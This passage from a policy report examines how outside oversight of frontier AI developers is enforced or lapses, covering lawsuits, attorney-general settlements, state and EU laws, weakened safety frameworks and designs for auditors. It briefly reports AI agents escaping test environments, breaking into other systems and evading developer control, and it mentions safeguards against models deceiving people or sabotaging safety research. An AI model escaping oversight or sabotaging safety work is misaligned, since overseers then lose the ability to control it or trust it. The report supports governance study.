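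Shareholders who sued would find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that read the risk report, heard the objections and released the model anyway would probably pass this test. Company charters usually protect directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, so a shareholder who won could expect little more than an order to stop or reconsider the release.

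OpenAI's nonprofit owns about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, so both could easily meet the threshold. But Microsoft profits from OpenAI's releases, and most of the nonprofit's directors also help run the business they would be suing.

Shareholders of a Delaware company can also sue its directors for failing to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. This claim does not depend on benefit status or a minimum stake. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder pursue it against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim against an AI developer's directors would be strongest if they had never arranged to hear about safety problems, and much weaker if they had received reports and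 made a bad decision. Shareholders tend to bring these cases only after a disaster has cost the company money.

Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only an ordinary majority to do this, unless its charter requires more. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. Nevada required a shareholder vote, but nobody outside the company had to agree, and the public did not find out for more than a year.

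### Attorneys general and charities

A state attorney general can act without owning shares, signing a contract or making a donation, because the office represents the public's interest in charitable assets. The attorney general has to show that a charity's directors misused its assets or neglected its purpose. A court can then order the directors to correct the breach or compensate the charity.

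California and Delaware used this power to negotiate with OpenAI instead of suing it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation, followed by concessions on safety and charitable assets. Some of the terms make violations easier to prevent or detect. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the business's mission, which leaves time to ask a court to intervene. Leaders of the nonprofit and the business must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff, and California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

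Some of OpenAI's commitments would be much easier to enforce than others. If the company released a model after its Safety and Security Committee had refused consent, the committee's records would probably show it. Proving that directors had considered shareholders' profits when they should have considered only the mission would be far harder, because that depends on what they were thinking. The contract containing the committee's approval right is not public, so outsiders might not recognize a breach.

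This power also covers only charities. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic are ordinary businesses or benefit corporations, so a state cannot use charity law to make them keep a promise about a board or a trust.

An attorney general can also decide not to act. In April 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and six months later he made his own agreement with the company. His office has had little technical expertise for cases like this, though Hirst and Hossain note in a law firm's review of California's new AI laws that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

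### Donors, rivals and the time limit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In *Musk v. Altman*, he argued that these donations had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders broke it by turning the organization into a closed, profit-seeking business. According to Fortune, he asked the court to award $150 billion to charity and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

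Donors have not always been able to bring such a case. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained why Musk could. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. Later decisions extended it to some donors.

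If OpenAI's business ignored the Safety and Security Committee, a current director of the nonprofit, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, could probably sue on the nonprofit's behalf, even if the other directors opposed the suit.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any right to sue because he donated through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. These funds legally own the donated money, and the donor only recommends where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had followed his advice. She also thought that ruling otherwise would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

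Musk also had to prove that he gave the money for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general use does not create a trust. He said he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract could not control whether a nonprofit became a for-profit company. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

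Both sides had evidence for the trial. In November 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private notes that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, so that Tesla could fund it.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public (2026)). The jury therefore did not decide who was right. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller (2026)) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three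 years before he filed the case.

The court record helps explain that finding. Altman sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He said in court that the change was gradual and that he did not understand its full extent until 2023. Nobody appears to have told him, for example, that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its intellectual property to the new company.

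Other promises of oversight could face the same problem, since companies often weaken them in small steps. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that its nonprofit still controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. By the time he had a stronger case, the deadline to sue had passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, which is another reason the state is better placed than a donor to deal with gradual change.

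The verdict also left OpenAI's defenses undecided. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not consider whether Musk had "unclean hands" from trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026), but appeal courts usually defer to juries on factual questions such as when someone learned of a problem.

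The conditions Musk claimed did not include safety reviews or outside approval of releases, so a win would not have imposed either. Undoing the restructuring might have strengthened the nonprofit's control, but its directors would still have decided how to use that control.

Competitors have even fewer legal options. In the United States, a company can sue a rival for false advertising, but it must show that the false statements hurt its own business. Musk's lawsuit originally included such a claim, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in May 2025.

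### Misleading the public

Governments can also act against a company that misleads its customers, whether or not the company is a charity. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would clearly qualify, but a broken promise about a review board is less certain to, because many customers have never heard of the board.

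In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. This is slow, but the order can require independent oversight. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors, who could be removed only by a supermajority vote, and an outside assessor approved by the FTC. If the FTC found that an AI developer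 had deceived its customers, it could ask for similar oversight of safety.

States have their own consumer protection laws, which often allow fines for a first offense. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the marketing trade publication PPC Land, a central issue in the complaint is the conflict between OpenAI's public statements on safety and what actually happened. Florida cited OpenAI's published mission, so even a very general promise can become evidence in a deception case.

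California's lawsuit of November 16, 2026, which followed the Hugging Face incident, is more directly about oversight. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

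The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither is a charity law, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI's directors put profit ahead of the mission. It can try to support the unfair competition claim by showing that the company's statements were misleading. The nuisance claim requires it to show that OpenAI interfered with rights the community shares.

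California is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Penalties would reach $1 million only after 400 violations, so the order may matter more to OpenAI than the fine. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which is awkward because the official responsible for protecting charitable assets is asking a charity to pay penalties.

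### Laws written for frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and made some of the developers' own promises legally binding. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to use any.

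Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. A developer's employees who report serious dangers have separate protection, but an outside group that finds a violation can only complain to the state or the press.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for developers' duties, August 2026 for fines |
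| Developers with the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Those with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

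The American fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations, but the state later reduced them.

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. This was the first model OpenAI had rated a High cybersecurity risk. The group said the rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

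OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had no definitive test of this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

The wording may have been unclear, but OpenAI wrote it and explained it only when releasing the model. If a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor at launch, its framework will rarely stop a release. A court might interpret the wording less favorably to OpenAI, but the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

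Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. A covered developer cannot avoid an audit by leaving it out of its framework, as it could in California.

European law also requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk and to reduce that risk, whatever they have promised. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, because a company can try to prove that it met its legal duties another way.

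The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, a stronger remedy than a fine against a company that wants to release quickly. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from tests and broken into other systems. These investigations may soon test whether the exemption applies to such incidents.

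### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework says an outside committee must approve every release, and a second developer promises no outside review. If both release a model without asking anyone, only the first has violated its framework. Its lawyers might well tell it to replace "must approve" with "may advise" in the next version.

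OpenAI's behavior in 2026 fits this pattern. In February, the Midas Project accused it of breaking its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI published the narrower Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the older document commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations and tests of its safeguards, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". Anthropic had also separated its legal obligations from its other promises in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

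This does not prove that SB 53 made either company less careful. A legal document needs precise wording, and a company may reasonably want to keep its more experimental commitments elsewhere. OpenAI's newer framework also covers smaller disasters than the old one, probably because SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes them. The law thus broadened OpenAI's binding promises in one respect, even though the company left out some of its voluntary ones.

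SB 53 also limits how far companies can benefit from keeping two sets of promises, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, wherever those statements appear. If OpenAI told the public that it was following its Preparedness Framework when it was not, the state could sue over the false statement. The FTC could try a similar argument about other public pledges, including the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. But a company can avoid such cases by announcing that it has changed its policy, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause.

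The best argument for letting developers write their own rules is that governments do not yet know enough to write good ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies' technical knowledge and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws, while officials check the companies' claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's 13 authors, has since joined Anthropic, though that does not make the argument wrong.

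The argument is stronger for technical tests than for independent oversight. Regulators may not know which evaluation best detects a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a rule that named one could soon be outdated. They need much less technical knowledge to require that someone outside management sees the results. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan and be honest about it. The Carnegie report also acknowledges that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models, because officials need staff and information to check a company's claims.

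## Why have so many of these arrangements lapsed?

Most of the arrangements that lapsed depended on the company they oversaw for money, staff or information, and the company lost little by dropping or weakening them. Competition gave companies more reason to avoid delays, and vague wording made broken promises hard to prove. No single cause explains every case. The public record may make oversight look less effective than it is, because companies rarely publicize disputes that ended in a quiet delay.

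### How often companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but gave no outsider a say over releases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

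Companies did worse on several indicators of outside scrutiny or internal checks. Half of them scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection met the researchers' standard for giving their trust and safety teams real authority.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, though it may have done so privately. Some high marks also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. The commitments' vague wording also left room for disagreement, and two researchers scoring separately gave the same answer 76% of the time. Many companies may already have been doing what they promised, so the scores do not show whether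 the commitments changed anything.

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more joined later. When the deadline came, the Midas Project found that most of the original 16 had not done everything they promised, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six other signatories that had not, including Mistral and Inflection.

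Stelling's team, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the industry's youth does not easily explain why most companies lacked governance provisions that a competitor had already adopted. A company that copied the best governance provisions from all its rivals would score 75% on governance, while the median was 20%.

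For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so it excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to pause some of their work later that year.

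### How the promises change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them count as improvements, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48%.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, Zhu checked whether readers could learn from it that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. They could not for 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. The overall rate of non-disclosure was 64%, or 30% if mentioning the general type of change counts as disclosure.

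One of these unannounced changes concerned outside access. The first version of OpenAI's framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The 2025 version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this in its list of 12 changes. xAI published four revisions without any account of the changes. The companies had promised in Seoul to explain such changes publicly and give their reasons, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

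Zhu used Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, to do the first round of coding and to check it. No other person coded the changes independently. Disagreements in the checks were most common over whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

### Testing the explanations

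The cases are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, and several involve the same companies. But comparing them can still reveal where an explanation that fits one lapse fails to explain another.

Bargaining power explains much of what happened at DeepMind. Its founders could insist on an ethics board before the sale, but afterwards Google owned the technology. Even so, the ability of DeepMind's researchers to leave helped bring Google to a term sheet for Project Mario two years later. OpenAI had no buyer, so a completed sale cannot explain its directors' defeat in 2023. The attorneys general obtained their concessions in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure, but they kept legal powers to use afterwards, while DeepMind's founders had nothing comparable that they could safely use.

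Some arrangements lose the people who supported them. Google's founders backed the purchase of DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai was running Google when the talks over Project Mario became difficult. *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, notes that the founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai but were no longer active enough to offset his shorter-term focus. DeepMind Health does not fit this pattern, because Mustafa Suleyman, who had chosen its reviewers, was still there and helped announce the reorganization that ended their panel. Anthropic's founders were also still in charge when the company withdrew its promise to pause.

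Overseers' dependence on the company explains more of the cases. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they lacked the staff and computers to carry on without his supporters. DeepMind Health's panel disappeared along with the unit it reviewed. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial exception, because Meta has followed the board's binding rulings even though it pays for the board. However, those rulings cost Meta much less than a delayed AI model would cost a developer.

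Vague or secret terms made other promises easy to abandon. Outsiders never learned what powers DeepMind's ethics board had. Stelling and colleagues found that, more recently, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils in its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that some commitments are so hard to measure that a reviewer's verdict could be highly open to interpretation. But clear terms are not enough. The powers of OpenAI's nonprofit board were public, and Anthropic's original promise to pause was clear enough for critics to see what the company had given up.

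Overseers can also damage an arrangement by pursuing their own interests. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later. The *Book review* quotes a passage from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis was angry that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him". This gave DeepMind a reason to distrust outsiders, though it does not explain why Google resisted Project Mario. Self-interest does not explain the Axon case either, since the members who resigned had no competing drone to promote.

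Competition became much more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the same review, OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby a few months later, "This is wartime." The added competition helps explain Microsoft's rush to launch the new Bing and the clauses that let developers relax safeguards when rivals do. But it came too late to explain why Project Mario failed to produce a deal in 2018, or why Google closed its advisory council in 2019.

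Managers may also change their minds in good faith. Anthropic published long arguments for withdrawing its promise to pause, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Revisions made in good faith could mostly weaken promises if the first frameworks were too ambitious and companies learned what they could realistically do. Good faith does not explain as well why companies were less likely to announce the weaker promises. Zhu does not infer bad intent from this, since the people who write the announcements may just prefer to describe what they have added. A lapse also need not involve a change of mind about the rules, as when Microsoft skipped the joint safety board in India.

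Of these explanations, overseers' dependence on the company has the most support. Competition gives managers a stronger reason to override an overseer, and vague terms make it easier to do so without a visible breach, but dependence largely determines who wins an open disagreement. Even managers who make a promise sincerely cannot be sure what they or their successors will do later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that intends to be careful cannot credibly promise to remain so without outside enforcement, since shareholders may push it to cut corners.

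### What breaking a promise costs

A simple model shows why enforcement matters. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the penalty if they do. If the company cares only about money, the promise holds when

p × L ≥ G.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model without outside approval, and the overseers want 30 more days to test it. The model would bring in about $6 billion a year, so releasing it immediately would gain the company roughly $500 million in sales. If the chance of detection is 50% and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, a thousandth of the gain. Certain detection would raise it to only $1 million. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $1 billion for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

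Besides being fined, a company could lose customers and researchers, and a regulator might stop it from selling the model. Developers generally do not need a license to release a model, but the European Commission can restrict its sale, which has a similar effect to revoking a license. The table adds these costs for an imaginary company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a quarter of it from Europe. It counts lost sales on both sides without subtracting the costs the company would save.

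| What happens if someone detects the breach | Assumed cost | Expected penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fine | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Distrust costs the company 1% of a year's revenue | $500 million | $250.5 million |
| Twenty senior researchers leave, at $10 million each to replace | $200 million | $350.5 million |
| A 30% chance of losing all European sales for a month | $312.5 million | $507 million |

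With these figures, keeping the promise is more profitable than breaking it only if the company risks losing European sales, and then only slightly. If the chance of detection were 40% instead of 50%, the expected penalty would be about $405 million, less than the company would gain by breaking the promise.

The consequences for a developer of breaking a commitment are hard to estimate, but there are reasons to think they are often minor. Breaches can take a long time to detect. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, for example, and the public learned of it in 2024. Damage to a developer's reputation may not matter much either. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and by that autumn it was preparing to sell shares at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. But Anthropic announced that change of policy, and investors might punish a secret breach more severely.

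Threatening to resign works only if many people are willing to leave. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how its author spent months asking people to help preserve the laboratory's commitment not to support autonomous weapons, and nearly all of them declined. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, but their aim was to reverse a decision by the board, so a company may lose more staff by obeying its overseers than by defying them.

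A company that changes the promise before acting avoids most of these penalties and mainly risks bad publicity. Zhu's results suggest that many readers would not notice the change.

The model treats the company as a single actor weighing costs and benefits, which leaves out the motives of individual managers. A chief executive might keep a promise that costs the company money because they think it is right, or break one that is worth keeping because the sales arrive this quarter and any penalty would come years later.

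### The case against a veto

Companies may have good reasons besides profit to refuse outsiders an approval right. One is that the overseers might answer to nobody. Customers can leave a company that blocks too many good products, and its directors can replace the chief executive. An overseer with no stake in the company loses nothing by blocking a useful model and may win praise for being careful. The public doesn't elect Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, or the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

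This is a serious objection, but it applies to executives as well. The people a release might harm cannot remove the chief executive, and at Anthropic the founders will hold enough votes to protect themselves from outside shareholders. Overseers can also be more accountable than the objection implies. The members of Meta's Oversight Board serve limited terms and publish their decisions. The objection is stronger for OpenAI's committee, which keeps its proceedings confidential, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it has been too strict or too lenient.

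Overseers may also know too little about AI, as DeepMind found when it had to educate the members of its ethics board. A board without expertise might block a safe model because a test result sounds frightening, or approve a dangerous one because management's explanation sounds reasonable.

Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee shows that a company can find an overseer with deep technical knowledge, although he had previously worked at OpenAI. Overseers can also hire experts, and they do not have to run the tests themselves. In the Tarn example, a committee could easily see that the model had failed its test. It would need much more help to decide whether a model adds significantly to dangers that competitors have already created. Nobody appears to have compared the decisions of independent overseers with those of executives, so we do not know which group makes fewer mistakes.

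Delay can also do harm. A model that finds software flaws could help companies fix them before criminals exploit them, and one that speeds up medical research could save lives. The victims of a bad release are visible, but people who would have benefited from a delayed one usually never find out, so they do not complain. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sick. Overseers judged only by the disasters they prevent might behave the same way.

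The few known figures suggest that review need not take very long. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that an outside body test models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's committee formally requested only two delays in roughly its first two years, though their length is not public. Executives also delay models without any veto, as Anthropic did in November 2026. For most products, a month's wait matters little to users compared with years of use. The wait could harm them much more if attackers already had a similar model and the delayed one would help defenders.

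The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because a veto at one company does not bind the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Its investors also have a lot to lose. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. If one company pauses, less careful developers may set the pace, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its promise to pause. Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments.

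How much this matters depends on the danger. A veto at one company can do little by itself to slow the whole industry. But blocking a model that gives novices working help with a pathogen prevents some harm, unless competitors' models already give the same help. A company is also much less likely to fall behind competitors by waiting ten days for a filter than by pausing for six months.

Matching one's rivals is also risky. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risk against their competitors', one company's lower standards also lower the baseline for the others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure, with the market rewarding laboratories that follow a rival in weakening safety standards. Companies that refuse a veto because their rivals have none may therefore all end up with weaker protections than any would have chosen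 alone.

A rule covering every company would remove much of this objection but is hard to agree on. Hassabis said in February 2025 that rules on AI work only if most nations accept them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. His 2026 plan would start with voluntary tests and might later require every frontier model to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Such a requirement would not stop a foreign company from releasing a model elsewhere.

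### Successes that nobody reports

Failures are easier to find than successes. Nine resignations at Axon made the news, but reporters are unlikely to hear about a product team that drops a risky feature after a private warning. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* notes that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes. This committee was not independent, and it has received far less attention than Google's council, which lasted nine days. The public learned of the delays at OpenAI only through Musk's lawsuit.

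Some failures, however, stay hidden. The public might never have heard about Microsoft's test in India without a former employee's account, and Zhu found dozens of promises that companies had weakened without clearly announcing the change. The reported cases may exaggerate how often oversight fails, but they could also miss failures that nobody had a reason to reveal.

A committee that never blocks a release might be useless, or it might be so effective that managers fix problems before asking for approval, so counting blocked releases would not show whether oversight works. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Zico Kolter's testimony comes closest to such a count at a frontier developer, but it gives a number only for formal requests.

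## Which designs could make independent oversight last?

Independent oversight is most likely to last if the law requires it, the company cannot choose or dismiss its overseers, and the company cannot release a model without their consent. No arrangement that AI developers had adopted by December 2026 meets all three conditions. Two proposals come close. One is the federal agency Dario Amodei has called for, which would have the power to block unsafe models. The other is Demis Hassabis's standards body, if its tests become compulsory. The White House accord, the newest commitment in force, lets each company pick its own auditor and has no penalties.

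### Choices for a company's own board

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett and two colleagues, divides the design of a board into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. For example, the board might advise the directors, review releases or hear from whistleblowers, and it could be part of the company or a separate legal entity.

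The paper offers options to companies that want to be overseen, and a company that adopts all five can usually change them later. An article in Lawfare, written after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, suggested protecting a laboratory's internal overseers the way the US government protects independent agencies. Traditionally, the heads of these agencies serve fixed terms, and the president can remove them only for good cause. A similar rule at OpenAI would stop the other directors from removing Zico Kolter because his committee had delayed a model, but executives could still withhold test results from him.

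### How much an auditor can see

An auditor checks a company's claims against the evidence and usually leaves the decisions to the company. In January 2026 AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At the highest level, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

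A common scale would make audits easier to compare. Without one, two companies could both announce a successful audit even if one auditor spent a week typing requests into a model and the other read the internal test records and questioned the staff.

Embedded evaluators, with their employee-like access, are one way to reach the higher levels. Amodei, Sam Altman and other company leaders said in September 2026 that they wanted them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that followed within days, set out terms for making the evaluators credible:

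- A company should embed several organizations. It should not own or govern any of them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
- Evaluators should see the same systems and data as senior employees who do similar work, and be able to speak to staff one-on-one.
- They should be able to go directly to the company's board and publish what they find, after a time-limited check for matters such as trade secrets and security.
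- The company should not retaliate over an unflattering finding, and the evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive one.

If evaluators could contact the board directly, directors would not have to rely on the chief executive's account, as OpenAI's directors did in 2022. But the conditions do not give evaluators a vote on releases. They also protect evaluators without offering similar protection to the employees who talk to them. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff now had to guess what conduct could get them fired. Even with office and system access, evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

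Some of the signatories run organizations that evaluate AI models, so they would benefit from more demand for this work. But the conditions would restrict them too, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun using AEF-1, a standard that defines similar terms.

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the letter with three others on AI governance. All four called for independent oversight, including one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and another by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations. Relatively few people had signed more than one, which Pielemeier took as a sign of poor coordination between the groups.

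Even good evaluators need someone to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this point in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), and wanted common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix the failures. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would at least require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators.

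### Hassabis's standards body

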